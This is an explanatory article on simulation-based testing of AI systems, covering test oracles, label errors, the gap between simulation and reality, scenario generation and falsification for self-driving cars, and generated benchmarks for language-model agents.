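# Simulation-based testing of AI systems with known correct answers, and how far the simulator's match to reality limits the results

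## The oracle problem and what a simulator offers

Simulation-based testing puts an AI system into a situation generated by a computer program and checks what the system does. The system under test might be a robot arm, the software that steers a car, or a language model that changes flight bookings for customers. One advantage is that a simulated crash injures nobody. Another is that the program stores a description of the situation, and testers can often read the correct answer from it instead of working it out themselves. It is a separate and harder question whether testers can learn much about a real street or a real customer from an answer that is correct inside the program.

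For many tasks, the correct answer is hard to establish. A tester can check a program that adds up invoices by doing the sum another way. But to test a driving system on a photograph of a wet street at dusk, somebody has to decide how many pedestrians are in it, where each one stands, and whether the dark shape by the bus stop is a person or a bin. To test whether a coding agent can repair a fault in a large program, somebody has to decide what counts as a repair.

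In software engineering, a *test oracle* is whatever a tester uses to determine which output is correct for a given input. The term seems to date from 1978. William Howden, a computer scientist at the University of California at San Diego, traces it to his *Introduction to the Theory of Testing* of that year, and *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, also credits him. The survey formally defines an oracle D as a function that takes a record of a test's input and output and returns true or false, though for some tests it may return nothing. It also posits an ideal oracle G that always gives the right answer. D is *sound* if D(a) implies G(a) for every test record a, so that D never accepts wrong behaviour. It is *complete* if G(a) implies D(a) for every a, so that D accepts all right behaviour. Barr and colleagues call G the "ground truth" and concede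 that nobody can know it outside the most trivial cases. People who test AI systems use the phrase in a more modest sense, for the facts against which they check an output, such as where a pedestrian actually stood.

Elaine Weyuker's 1982 paper *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* discusses programs for which no practical oracle exists. According to Howden, Weyuker suggested writing a second program, perhaps simpler and slower, and comparing the outputs. This works tolerably for a payroll calculation but much less well for a street scene, because the second program would also have to recognise pedestrians. Researchers have since found partial ways round the problem, such as metamorphic testing, which checks whether outputs relate to one another as they should. Where these methods are not enough, a person has to judge whether the output is correct.

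### Answers made by hand

For images, the person draws outlines. *Unlimited Road-scene Synthetic Annotation (URSA) Dataset* (2018) gives a figure of 90 minutes per image for fine labelling of road scenes. Harder images take longer. Annotators spent 11,827 hours on the 2,500 driving images of *MUSES* (2024), averaging from 3 hours for an easy scene to 8 hours 40 minutes for a very hard one. Nearly half of that time went on quality control, in which another annotator checked the first one's work for mistakes.

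In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) rechecked the pedestrian labels in KITTI, a collection of street images that researchers have long used to test object detectors. They found that at least 18% of the labels were missing or badly placed. Correcting them took a lot of work. Each box took about 104 seconds of annotators' time to draw and another 125 seconds to decide whether it held a pedestrian, with 48 separate answers per box on average.

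*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, larger re-annotation covering four datasets, in which experts searched sampled images for every visible object. The original KITTI labels lacked 41.5% of these objects, and those of Cityscapes, another street dataset, lacked 11.1%. The KITTI figure overstates the problem because it includes objects in regions that the original labellers had deliberately marked "don't care", and a large share of the missed objects are small. Under a stricter count, limited to objects at least 40 pixels tall on which annotators largely agreed, the missing boxes come to 2.4% of the original number. The new labels, produced with three rounds of searching for overlooked objects, still lacked 11.6% of what the experts could see in KITTI. The detectors' rankings hardly changed between the old and new labels, so the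 errors seem to distort the scores more than the rankings.

No amount of money would fix every labeling problem. People disagree about what some distant, blurry objects are, and there may be no single right label to recover from the picture. Penquitt and colleagues therefore record each object's class as a probability distribution based on the answers of at least 11 people.

Open-ended tasks are no easier to check. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects, and its oracle is a set of automated tests that a model's repair must pass. Three experts reviewed each problem before it went into the set. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers re-examined 138 problems that one strong model did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them.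 That rate does not carry over to the full set, because a strong model is more likely to fail faulty problems, but the review still found about 82 faulty problems in the set of 500. The most common flaw was a test that required an implementation detail, such as a particular function name, that the problem description never mentioned. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were also broken.

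Those tests mostly reject good work, but the same kind of test can also accept work that nobody wants. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of the projects behind SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 code changes written by AI. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed the automated tests, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. The maintainers could object to the code's quality as well as its function, so their standard was broader than the tests'. Measured against their judgement, though, the oracle was unsound as well as incomplete, even though experts had already checked it by hand.

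### What the simulator has on record

A simulator stores the position of every pedestrian as numbers and computes the picture from them, whereas a person labeling a photograph has to work out the scene from the picture.

The technique is older than driving simulators. Howden gives the small example of a program that merges two sorted files into one. The generator can record the lengths of the two test files as it writes them, and the merged file's length must equal their sum, which can be checked without anyone inspecting the output. The check is only partial, since a merged file of the right length may still have its records in the wrong order.

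Simulation greatly reduced the time needed to label images. *Playing for Data* (2016) took street scenes from a commercial video game and labelled them in 7 seconds each, 771 times faster than the rate reported for Cityscapes. People still had to name the surfaces that the game drew, because the researchers had no access to its code. URSA, also built on a game, needed 426 hours of annotators' time in total, after which it could produce any number of labelled images without further annotation.

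The "answer" a tester wants from a simulator may be any of three different things. Suppose a simulated pedestrian walks out from behind a parked van. The *state* is the position, speed and type of every object, including the pedestrian's exact position even while the van hides them. The *label* is what a perfect observer would report from the sensor's position, so the correct label for a camera image contains no pedestrian while the van hides them completely. The *verdict* is whether the car behaved acceptably, which may depend on whether it should have slowed beside the van in case someone was there.

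A simulator gives the state directly. The Open Simulation Interface, a standard from the industry body ASAM (2024), defines a message called GroundTruth that describes the simulated objects exactly in one global coordinate system. The standard's *SensorView Class Reference* separates this message from the input to a simulated sensor, which is derived from the ground truth in a further step.

The correct label has to be computed from the simulator's state, and that computation can go wrong. In CARLA, a driving simulator that many researchers use, every object has a bounding box, and CARLA's *Bounding boxes* shows how to read the boxes and project them into the camera's view. Projection alone would also put a box around a car hidden behind a building. Chaar, Raiyn and Weidl (2024), in *Improve Bounding Box in Carla Simulator*, therefore start with the coordinates of all the objects on the map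 and filter out those the sensor cannot see. The 2025 version of *Improve bounding box in Carla Simulator* includes a case in which an earlier filter, based on a simulated laser scanner, dropped two objects that were visible in the image. The new method checks every pixel in the box and keeps an object if any part of it is visible. A tester who thinks it unfair to fail a detector for missing a car when only three pixels of its bumper are visible would choose a different rule and compute different labels from the same state.

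The verdict needs still more from outside the simulator. CARLA's *Sensors reference* lists a collision detector that registers an event whenever the vehicle carrying it hits something. The event is a reliable fact about the simulated world. But the detector logs a collision both for a car that rolls back into the one behind it at a red light, which has done something wrong, and for a car that hits a traffic cone while swerving to avoid a child, which probably has not. Somebody has to write down a standard of conduct to turn the event into a pass or a fail. When people describe a simulated test as correct by construction, they mean that its answer follows from the way they built it. The strength of that claim depends on which answer they mean, and it is strongest for the state.

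### When a simulated verdict misleads

Driving researchers call a test situation a *scenario*. It covers the road, the weather, the other road users and how they all behave over time, usually with parameters such as speed or distance that testers can vary. In an *open-loop* test, the system receives fixed inputs, such as a recorded video, and its actions don't change them. In a *closed-loop* test, its actions change what it observes next. If the car brakes late, the next image shows the van closer. Closed-loop tests can therefore expose mistakes that build on one another, but they require a simulator that reproduces the braking accurately as well as the images. The choice between them matters for results. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, note earlier findings that offline and online tests can differ in which inputs cause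 a failure.

The *reality gap* is the difference between what happens in simulation and in the corresponding real situation. Lambertenghi and colleagues look for it in six places: the static scene, the other road users, the sensors, the car's estimate of its own position, the steering and brakes, and the computer that runs the driving software. An experiment can combine real and simulated versions of these, as when a real car on an empty track reacts to virtual traffic.

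*Fidelity* is how accurately a simulator reproduces a particular property of the real world. The property has to be named because a simulator may match real braking distances closely but real camera noise hardly at all. *Representativeness* is how closely the simulated situations and responses match those the system will meet in use. A simulator with accurate physics that only covers dry motorways at noon has high fidelity, but it is a poor guide to how a delivery van will perform on dark, wet city streets.

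Neither term refers directly to whether a verdict will hold. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality in driving tests, and 76% of them set out to reduce it, mostly by making scenarios, road users and sensor data more realistic. Only 61 measured more than one factor that might matter, such as sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. A more lifelike image may or may not change the verdict, so testers have to check.

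For any one scenario, with the same standard of conduct applied on both sides, there are four possible outcomes.

| | **The real system passes** | **The real system fails** |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes in simulation** | The simulated pass holds | False confidence |
| **Fails in simulation** | False alarm | The simulated failure holds |

A *false alarm* is a failure in simulation that does not occur in reality. It wastes engineers' time on a defect of the simulator. *False confidence* is a pass in simulation where the real system fails, which can happen when the simulated world is less demanding than the real one. It is usually the more dangerous error and the harder one to notice. As a hypothetical example, suppose a system fails 40 of 1,000 simulated scenarios. Engineers repeat those 40 on a test track, find that 30 fail there too, and dismiss the other 10 as false alarms. Suppose also that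 20 of the 960 simulated passes would have failed on the track. Simulation and reality agree in 970 of the 1,000 cases, but the simulator has missed 20 of the 50 real failures. Engineers who repeat only the failures will not discover this, and repeating the passes would take 960 more runs.

These errors differ from an oracle's ordinary mistakes, although the vocabulary overlaps. Cem Kaner's *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* also uses "false alarm" for an oracle's rejection of behaviour that was fine, and "miss" for the opposite mistake. Both are misjudgements of a run that has taken place. In the table, the oracle may have judged the simulated run correctly, but the verdict still misleads because the real run goes differently. Testers need verdicts on real runs to fill in the right-hand side of the table. No program holds the state of a real run, so somebody has to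 measure or label it, which adds expense and error.

Testing a driving system only in the real world is impractical, although it would remove the gap between simulator and reality. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres to show, with statistical confidence, a death rate comparable to that of human drivers. The software also keeps changing, so evidence from the last hundred million kilometres may not apply to the next version. The situations of most interest are rare, and staging them on public roads exposes other people to the failures the test is meant to find. Simulated runs cost less, and many can run at once.

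## How a generator produces a test together with its answer

A simulated driving test usually has six steps. Someone first chooses the scenario's parameters, such as the car's speed and the pedestrian's position. The simulator uses them to build the scene, giving every object coordinates, and then renders what the car's sensors would record. Separate code reads the labels from the simulator's state. The driving software receives the rendered image without the labels and decides whether to brake. Finally, a program compares the car's motion with a written requirement to compute the verdict. In a closed-loop test, the simulator returns to the rendering step many times a second.

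### A braking test worked through

Suppose the parameters put a car on a straight road at 15 m/s (54 km/h), with a pedestrian 1.7 m tall standing in its lane 30 m ahead. In the standard model of a camera, an object of height H at distance Z appears f × H / Z pixels tall, where f is the focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the pedestrian appears about 57 pixels tall (1,000 × 1.7 / 30). The generator can calculate the correct box around the pedestrian from these numbers alone.

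Suppose the detector finds the pedestrian in this first image. The software takes 0.5 s to react, during which the car covers 7.5 m, and the car then brakes at 6 m/s². A car braking steadily at a rate a from speed v travels v²/2a before it stops, which here is 225/12, or 18.75 m. In total, the car travels 26.25 m and stops 3.75 m short of the pedestrian. If the written requirement is that the car must stop before it reaches the pedestrian, the car passes the test.

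If the car brakes at only 4.5 m/s², as it might on a slippery road, the braking distance grows to 25 m and the total to 32.5 m, so the car hits the pedestrian at about 4.7 m/s and the verdict is a fail. Every label still matches the simulated scene. The pedestrian was 30 m away and 57 pixels tall in the first image, and 22.5 m away and 76 pixels tall in the image from when the brakes came on.

The test result changes at a braking rate of 5 m/s², which stops the car in exactly 22.5 m. If the simulated car brakes at 6 m/s² but the real one manages only 4.5 m/s² on a wet street, the test gives false confidence. Someone has to measure the real car's braking to find this error, because checking the labels more carefully would not reveal it.

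The rendered image can mislead in the same way. Suppose the detector recognises a pedestrian 57 pixels tall in a clean rendered image, but needs 68 pixels in a noisy real one. On a real street it would detect the pedestrian at 25 m instead of 30 m, and even with good brakes the car would need 1.25 m more than that to stop. The labels are correct because they match the simulated scene, even if that scene looks little like a real street.

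A test can have a correct answer without being representative, even when the generator simulates no physics. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus is a set of puzzles in which a solver sees a few examples of one coloured grid turning into another and has to work out the rule. A generator can write the input and output grids together, so it has the answer from the start. *ARC-GEN* (Moffitt, 2025) compares three such generators. One of them, RE-ARC, is designed to vary features such as the colours and grid size more widely than the original puzzles do. Programs from another project, BARC, succeeded on only 3.7% of RE-ARC's examples, but on all the examples from Moffitt's own generator, which stays close enough to the original puzzles to reproduce all of them. RE-ARC's answers were correct, but the programs solved a narrower problem than the one RE-ARC tests. Whether that counts against the programs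 depends on which problem the tester cares about.

### Choosing the scenarios

One run of the braking test covers one pedestrian at one distance. To learn more, testers need many scenarios, and how they choose them determines what the number of failures means.

The simplest way to generate test scenes is to draw them at random from a description. *Scenic* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) presents a programming language, also called Scenic, for writing such descriptions. A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over scenes. One line can place a car anywhere from 20 to 40 m ahead of the camera, with every distance equally likely, and another can turn it up to 5° away from the direction of the road. The tester can add hard requirements that every scene must meet, and soft ones that must hold with at least a stated probability. Some requirements apply by default, such as the rule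 that two objects cannot overlap. If a scene breaks a requirement, Scenic discards it and draws another. In the paper's experiments, all reasonable scenarios needed at most several hundred attempts, which took a few seconds.

In one of these experiments, a simple driving agent turned right at a junction in the CARLA simulator while another car ran a red light. The other car's speed varied at random between 5 and 12 m/s, and the traffic light's timing and the junction also varied. The written requirement was that the two cars stay more than 5 m apart. In 2,000 runs on each of two maps, the agent broke this rule in about 21% of runs on one map and 17% on the other.

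Because the draws were random, the 21% estimates the share of failures among all the scenes that the program describes on that map. With 2,000 runs, the sampling error is roughly plus or minus two percentage points. The figure is not a crash rate for real roads, because every scene contained a driver running a red light, and the speeds of real drivers who do that may not be spread evenly between 5 and 12 m/s. The agent also had no perception software, so the test could not reveal a failure to see the other car.

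A description in code also lets testers vary one thing at a time. In one image used by Fremont and colleagues, a detector mistook one car for three, so its precision (the share of its boxes that match a real object) was 33.3%. They generated 150 variants with other car models and colours, and precision averaged 80.3%. When they changed the background instead, it averaged 50.5%. The mistake therefore seemed to depend more on the car than on its surroundings, and further variants showed that the car's closeness and angle also mattered.

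*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) used Scenic to describe a pedestrian who hesitates while crossing. Three numbers varied: the delay before the pedestrian set off (7 to 15 s), the distance walked before the pause (4 to 7 m) and the length of the pause (1 to 3 s). Of 1,294 simulated tests, 2% broke the requirement that the car and the pedestrian stay more than 2.5 m apart, measured between their centres. The car's front bumper was 2.1 m from its centre and its side 0.95 m, so the limit left 0.4 m in front of the bumper but 1.55 m beside the door, before subtracting anything for the pedestrian's body. A run could therefore fail without a near miss. The team later ran seven of the cases on a test track.

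Random sampling takes many samples and a long time when failures are rare. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) reports that estimating a failure probability of 0.0002 at a simulated intersection took 6 million random samples and 4.2 days. For a simulated lander that failed about six times in ten million, random sampling took 2 billion samples and 520 days.

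#### Solving for scenes that fit a description

Some situations are easier to describe by what has to happen than by where everything starts. In an overtake, one car might start 10 to 20 m behind another in the same lane, move out to the left, and end 5 to 10 m ahead of it in the original lane. Randomly chosen starting points would rarely produce this. ASAM's OpenSCENARIO DSL language lets testers state such conditions without specifying how to achieve them.

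*Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool, RoadLogic, that generates simulations from these descriptions. It divides the road into cells one metre long and one lane wide. A constraint solver looks for a sequence of moves through the cells that meets every condition and avoids collisions, and a motion planner turns the moves into paths that a car could physically drive. After the simulation, a monitor rejects the run if it doesn't comply with the original description. This confirms that the test is the one the tester asked for, but judging the system under test takes a separate requirement.

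The researchers generated ten runs for each of seven descriptions, and all 70 matched their descriptions. However, the runs for any one description were very similar, because the solver typically makes a new plan by changing the last step of the old one. If a driving system failed eight of ten such runs, it might have failed practically the same test eight times. Those failures would prove that the system can fail in a situation that fits the description, but they would be weak evidence of how often it does.

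Bartocci and colleagues also drew the starting distances and other parameters at random before calling the solver. This made the runs much more varied, but some no longer matched the description and others hit the time limit. A failure count from this version is closer to a failure rate, but it still leaves out the scenes that the solver could not arrange in time, which may be harder or easier than the rest for the system under test.

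#### Searching for failures

*Falsification* is a search for scenarios in which the system breaks its requirement. It works best with a numerical margin of safety that shows how close each run came to failing. In the braking example, the margin is the distance left in front of the pedestrian, which was 3.75 m in the run that passed and −2.5 m in the run that failed. A search can make small changes to the scenario and keep those that reduce the margin, even before it has found a crash.

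*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) describes a toolkit of the same name that computes such a margin from a formally written requirement. Some of its samplers ignore earlier results, while others use them to decide what to try next. In one test, a car had to steer around a broken-down vehicle and some traffic cones. The search could vary the positions of the objects, the colour of the broken-down vehicle, and the moving car's speed and reaction time. It found a failure that few people would have thought to test for. When the broken-down vehicle was orange, the neural network failed to detect the cones in front of it, so the car changed lanes too late and crashed.

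*Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) applies falsification to an automatic emergency braking system much like the one in the worked example. The method combines a search over the whole car's behaviour with a separate analysis of the neural network that detects obstacles. A detector's mistake matters to this search only if it can lead the car to break its requirement.

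Evolutionary search is another way to do this, and researchers have used it on a pedestrian-warning system, among others. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) lists genetic algorithms, a type of evolutionary search, among the optimisation methods used for falsification. The search starts with a population of scenarios and scores each with a *fitness function*, such as the margin. It keeps the scenarios with the smallest margins, combines their parameters, makes small random changes and runs the new scenarios.

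For instance, with the delay still 0.5 s and the braking still 6 m/s², a car at 14 m/s with a pedestrian 30 m ahead stops with 6.7 m to spare. A car at 12 m/s with a pedestrian 20 m ahead stops with 2 m to spare, so both scenarios pass. A new scenario that combines the speed of the first with the distance of the second fails, because the car needs 23.3 m to stop and has only 20 m. The search would then produce variants of the new scenario, most of which would also fail.

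After a few generations, the number of failures depends largely on how long the search has run. *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* (2021) compared a sampler that spread its scenarios evenly over the possible values with two that learned from earlier results. Both learning samplers found more failures. The paper gives confidence intervals only for the first sampler, because the calculation assumes uniform random sampling. The learning sampler with slightly fewer failures found a more diverse set, which may be more useful to an engineer than a larger number of near-copies.

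It can be unclear whether a published failure figure comes from random or guided sampling. Dreossi and colleagues report that a controller for balancing a pole on a moving cart failed in 38 of 1,000 settings. They describe the sampling as guided by the controller's reward in the text, but as random in a caption. The 3.8% is an estimate of the controller's failure rate only if the caption is right.

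Testers can sometimes recover a rate from a biased search by *importance sampling*, which weights each run by how likely its scenario was under the original description relative to the search. Suppose a dangerous group of scenarios makes up 1% of the description, but the search draws from it half the time. Each run in that group gets a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. If 200 of 1,000 runs fail, all within the group, the estimated failure rate is 200 × 0.02 / 1,000, or 0.4%, rather than the raw 20%. This method requires knowing both probabilities, which an ordinary genetic algorithm does not provide. It also corrects only for the search, so if the description misrepresents real traffic, the corrected rate does too.

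Low margins can come from defects in the simulator as well as in the car, so the failures found by searching for low margins may include more false alarms than those from a random sample. One way to check a failure is to look for similar scenes in real recordings. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (2021) points out that a scene drawn from a Scenic program is equivalent to a label, so the program can also serve as a query over labelled real data. An engineer could take a program that produces failures in simulation, find recorded scenes that match it, and check whether the system fails on those too.

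### Generated tests for language models

To test a language model that works with files and online services, a generator can write the files or record the services' responses instead of rendering images. It can then derive the correct answer from those files or responses.

*InfiniteScienceGym* (Bentham and Srikumar, 2026) generates repositories, which are folders of research data, and questions about them. Each repository starts from a *seed*, a number that fixes every random choice, so seed 118 always gives the same repository. The generator picks a scientific field, and a small language model, Qwen3 4B, generates a project in it, with hypotheses, variables and a folder structure. The project for seed 118 is about yeast strains that produce ethanol. The language model sets probability distributions for some variables, such as the fermentation temperature, and writes short functions that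 compute others from them, such as the rate at which the yeast consumes glucose. The generator then fills the files with numbers.

A separate question generator has access to the whole process. It might generate a question about the median leftover glucose recorded in files from a certain date, using only rows with a temperature of 35°C and a given range of biomass. It then applies the same filters to the data and computes the median. This answer is correct for those files even if no real yeast would behave as the simulation does.

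The generator can also make questions that are guaranteed to have no answer, for example by choosing filters that leave no rows or by asking for the median of a variable that isn't continuous. With real research data, an expert who labels a question unanswerable has to be sure that nobody could answer it from any file in the collection.

Five models attempted 500 questions, of which 361 had answers and 139 did not. The models could list folders, read files and run Python code. GPT-5.4 did best with 49.2%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 43.7%. Newer models have since replaced both. The other three scored between 24.2% and 29.7%. Since 27.8% of the questions were unanswerable, a program that always replied "not possible" would have beaten two of the five. One of these two was Qwen3 4B, which had written the repositories, but this did not seem to help it much.

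For the unanswerable questions, Bentham and Srikumar measured precision (the share of a model's "not possible" replies that were right) and recall (the share of unanswerable questions that the model identified). GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 80% and 83% on both. The weaker models were usually right when they replied "not possible", but they missed many of the unanswerable questions. The most common difficulty for all five models was selecting the right files and rows. The better models tended to write code for this, while the weaker ones often loaded whole files and tried to read the answer from them. In one example, a model counted 157 rows in a file that had 163.

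The questions come from templates and sound stilted, so other language models rewrote them as a scientist might ask them. This can make the stored answer wrong, because it stays the same even if the rewording changes the question's meaning. In a check of 50 questions, GPT-OSS 20B's rewordings kept the meaning 96% of the time, but Gemma 3 27B's did so only 62%. GPT-5.4's score fell to 48.0% on the GPT-OSS rewordings and 39.1% on the Gemma ones. Much of the drop on the Gemma rewordings was probably due to questions that no longer matched their answers.

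Nineteen experts from six fields looked at generated repositories and generally found their organisation, names and values plausible. This suggests that the repositories look realistic, but it doesn't show whether a model that does well on these files would also do well on a real laboratory's. Bentham and Srikumar themselves describe the main advantage as "control rather than realism".

#### Working backward from recorded calls

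A generator can avoid invented data by starting from real services. In *Firefly*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) call real online tools first, record what comes back, and then write a task whose answer is in the record. Usually, a language model writes a tool-use request first and then attempts it, but the request may be impossible, and nobody knows the right answer in advance.

The researchers began with about 3,000 servers for the Model Context Protocol, a common interface through which language models use tools. Only about 900 offered any tools. After excluding servers that required a login, kept information from one call to the next, had unclear documentation or did nothing useful, the researchers were left with 240 servers and 993 tools. These exclusions make the answers easier to check, but they remove much of what agents do in practice, such as changing a customer's booking.

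In an early trial, a language model called tools at random, and nearly all the resulting tasks were single lookups. The researchers therefore built a graph in which an arrow from one tool to another means that the second can use the first one's output. A language model judged which pairs fit together, producing about 83,000 arrows. A strong model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then followed the arrows, making real calls and recording each input and output, and wrote tasks from these records. One task asks whether amazon.com or netflix.com was registered first, and by how many years. The answer, amazon.com by three years, comes from the registration dates the model had looked up.

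This produced 9,275 candidate tasks. A language model judge rejected 4,131 of them, about 45%, because they were ambiguous, unrealistic, hard to check, unreadable or labeled with the wrong difficulty. That left 5,144 tasks. In a human audit of 50 accepted tasks, only 80% had a correct recorded answer. The process cost about $47,000, or roughly $9 per accepted task.

Lu and colleagues built the tasks mainly for training. After a small model trained on 4,944 of them, its score on the 200 held back for testing rose from 28.1% to 41.5%, close to the 42.2% scored by the much larger Claude Sonnet 4.6. The small model also improved on several tests built by other groups, including one with real servers, so it had learned more than the quirks of the recorded calls.

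Live services change, so an answer that was correct on the day of the recording may be wrong a week later. The researchers therefore replaced the services with a simulator that replays recorded outputs, for both training and testing. If a new call closely resembles a recorded one, a language model may write a suitable response. The simulator returns an error if the call differs too much from the recorded ones. In the evaluations, 34.7% of calls ended in this error.

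An agent that takes a valid route outside the records may therefore fail in the simulator when it would have succeeded on the live service, producing a false alarm. Lu and colleagues think this is uncommon. They found that about 24% of the calls in successful attempts departed from the recorded route, so the simulator allows some alternatives. In failed attempts, 66.8% of the calls departed from it in major ways. But that 66.8% may include good calls that nobody had recorded as well as bad ones, because either kind would probably return an error and could make the attempt fail.

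## Where the known answer is missing, incomplete or wrong

A generator stores the facts of every test it makes, so tests that check labels or planted answers rarely need a separate oracle, meaning a way to decide whether an output is correct. Tests that judge behaviour usually need one, because several responses to one situation may be acceptable. Labels can also be missing or wrong, for example when the simulator does not store the fact the tester needs, or when a later step changes the picture but not its label.

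### Rules that somebody has to write

Many researchers score planned driving with the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score, or EPDMS. It takes the positions of the road users and lanes as given and applies fixed rules to the car's path. It multiplies a weighted average of milder scores, such as progress along the route and lane keeping, by penalties for serious faults, such as causing a collision. Song, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *DriveCritic* that a car fails the lane-keeping rule if it stays more than 0.5 m from the centre of its lane for more than 2 s.

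Suppose a car moves 0.6 m to the left for 2.5 s to leave room for a stopped van. It fails under this rule, but would pass if the limit were 0.7 m or 3 s. The car's motion is the same in each case and every coordinate is correct, but the simulator's state can't show which limit is right.

Trained human drivers broke the lane-keeping rule in 10% of one set of recorded scenes and 13% of another, though they caused practically no collisions. Each scene scores either 0 or 1, so these rates follow from the drivers' average scores of 0.90 and 0.87.

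Song and colleagues then compared EPDMS with human preference on 1,166 pairs of paths, each made up of the human driver's path and an alternative. EPDMS favoured the preferred path in only 41.4% of pairs, below the 50% expected by chance. The researchers picked scenes where they expected EPDMS to do badly, so this figure does not measure its general accuracy. A single annotator, the paper's main author, made all the judgements. The human driver's path would not have been a reliable oracle either, because the annotator chose it in 92% of the pairs that traded lane keeping against progress but in only 60% of those that differed in progress alone.

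In a larger study, how often EPDMS agreed with human annotators depended heavily on the pass mark. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *DriveJudge*, collected 33,577 two-second windows of human driving from recordings with low rule-based scores, and asked annotators whether the driving was reasonable in the circumstances. The annotators judged only 15.3% of the windows to be failures. EPDMS gives a score between 0 and 1, so a tester has to choose the pass mark above which driving counts as acceptable. On a test set of 1,083 windows, the resulting verdicts agreed with the annotators 66.9% of the time with a pass mark of 0.7, 54.8% with 0.8 and 44.0% with 0.9. Passing every window would have produced 76.7% agreement, because only 23.3% of this set were failures. EPDMS probably does better on ordinary traffic, because these windows came from driving that the rules had scored badly.

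Sun and colleagues propose a tool in which a vision-language model selects the rules that apply to a scene and ordinary code then computes them. For instance, the model might switch off the lane rule when a car steers around roadworks. The larger version agreed with the annotators 81% to 84% of the time at the same three pass marks. But it learned when to switch rules off from annotators' answers, so it still depends on the judgement of whoever wrote the rules, as well as that of the annotators.

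A fixed rule can track something people care about and still leave out a great deal. In *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?* (2024), Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues had 50 people watch simulated drives, on a screen and through a virtual-reality headset, and rate their safety from 1 to 5. The tests required only that the car stay in its lane. Participants rated the drives that passed as safer than those that failed. But in one example, a car runs a red light without leaving its lane and passes the test. The simulator may well have recorded the light's colour, but the test had no rule that used it.

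The ratings are also an imperfect oracle. Participants felt safer when they could control the car's speed from a keyboard, although the car still steered itself and sometimes crashed. Their ratings seem to have partly reflected how much control they had rather than how safely the car drove.

### When the simulator cannot supply the label

Simulators usually output the facts their makers needed. PANGU, a simulator of planetary surfaces that the European Space Agency uses, reproduces cameras, laser scanners and radar in detail but cannot output a map of which pixels show sand and which show rock. A small company testing a rover's vision on PANGU's pictures would have no such map to check the results against, and might not be able to afford to extend the simulator.

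Attaoui and Pastore (2025), in *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth*, looked for substitutes. Their system under test was a neural network that labels each pixel of a Mars image as soil, sand, bedrock or rock. An evolutionary search varied the rover's position and orientation to find varied images on which the network did badly. Such a search normally needs the true labels to measure how badly the network did, so the researchers tried four measures that do not:

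- **Consistency:** mirror the image and check whether the predicted labels are mirrored too.
- **Noise resistance:** add slight random noise and check whether the labels stay the same.
- **Surprise:** measure how far the network's internal activity differs from its activity on the training images.
- **Uncertainty:** run the network five times with different parts switched off at random, and measure how much its predictions vary.

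#### A metamorphic relation worked through

The mirror check is an example of *metamorphic testing*. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the correct output, then checks whether the system's output changes as predicted. The expected relationship between the two outputs is called a *metamorphic relation*.

Suppose the network labels a row of six pixels as sand, sand, rock, rock, soil, soil. If the tester mirrors the picture, the labels should come out as soil, soil, rock, rock, sand, sand. If the network instead returns soil, soil, sand, rock, sand, sand, it has given the same patch of ground two different labels. The tester then knows that at least one of them is wrong, even without knowing what is really there.

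Attaoui and Pastore quantify the mismatch with a standard measure of overlap. For each type of ground, they divide the number of pixels with that label in both rows by the number with it in either row. Here the result is 1/2 for rock, 2/3 for sand and 1 for soil, with an average of 0.72. The search looks for images that lower this average.

A match is much weaker evidence than a mismatch. If the network mistakes the rock for sand in both pictures, its answers match and the test passes. The chosen relation may also not suit the task. Mirroring an image should not change which patches of Mars are rock, but it turns a left-turn sign into a right-turn sign. Attaoui and Pastore left out relations based on weather, which may not apply on Mars. For the mirror check, they used a version of the network that they had retrained partly on mirrored images, so that it would not fail merely because such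 images were unfamiliar.

#### How well the substitutes worked

The researchers needed the true labels to evaluate the substitutes, so they used their own simulator, MarsSim, which can output them. The four searches did not use these labels for scoring. For comparison, the researchers also selected images at random and ran a search guided by the labels. The table gives the median overlap between the network's predictions and the true labels, where 1 is perfect.

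| What guided the search | Overlap on the images found (lower means harder images) | Overlap on real Mars images after retraining on those found |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Consistency when mirrored | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Noise resistance | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Surprise | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Uncertainty | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Nothing (random selection) | 0.64 | 0.49 |

Three of the four substitutes found images at least as hard as those found with the true labels. Uncertainty did little better than random selection. Attaoui and Pastore suggest this is because a mismatch between mirrored predictions proves the network made a mistake, whereas an uncertain network may still be right.

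The benefit for retraining was modest. Extra training on the original images alone raised the median overlap on real images from 0.44 to 0.47. With the mirror check, the average rose from 0.49 to 0.52, compared with 0.51 for random selection. The worst results improved more. The 5th percentile rose from 0.01 to 0.20 with the mirror check, but extra training on the original images alone raised it to 0.17.

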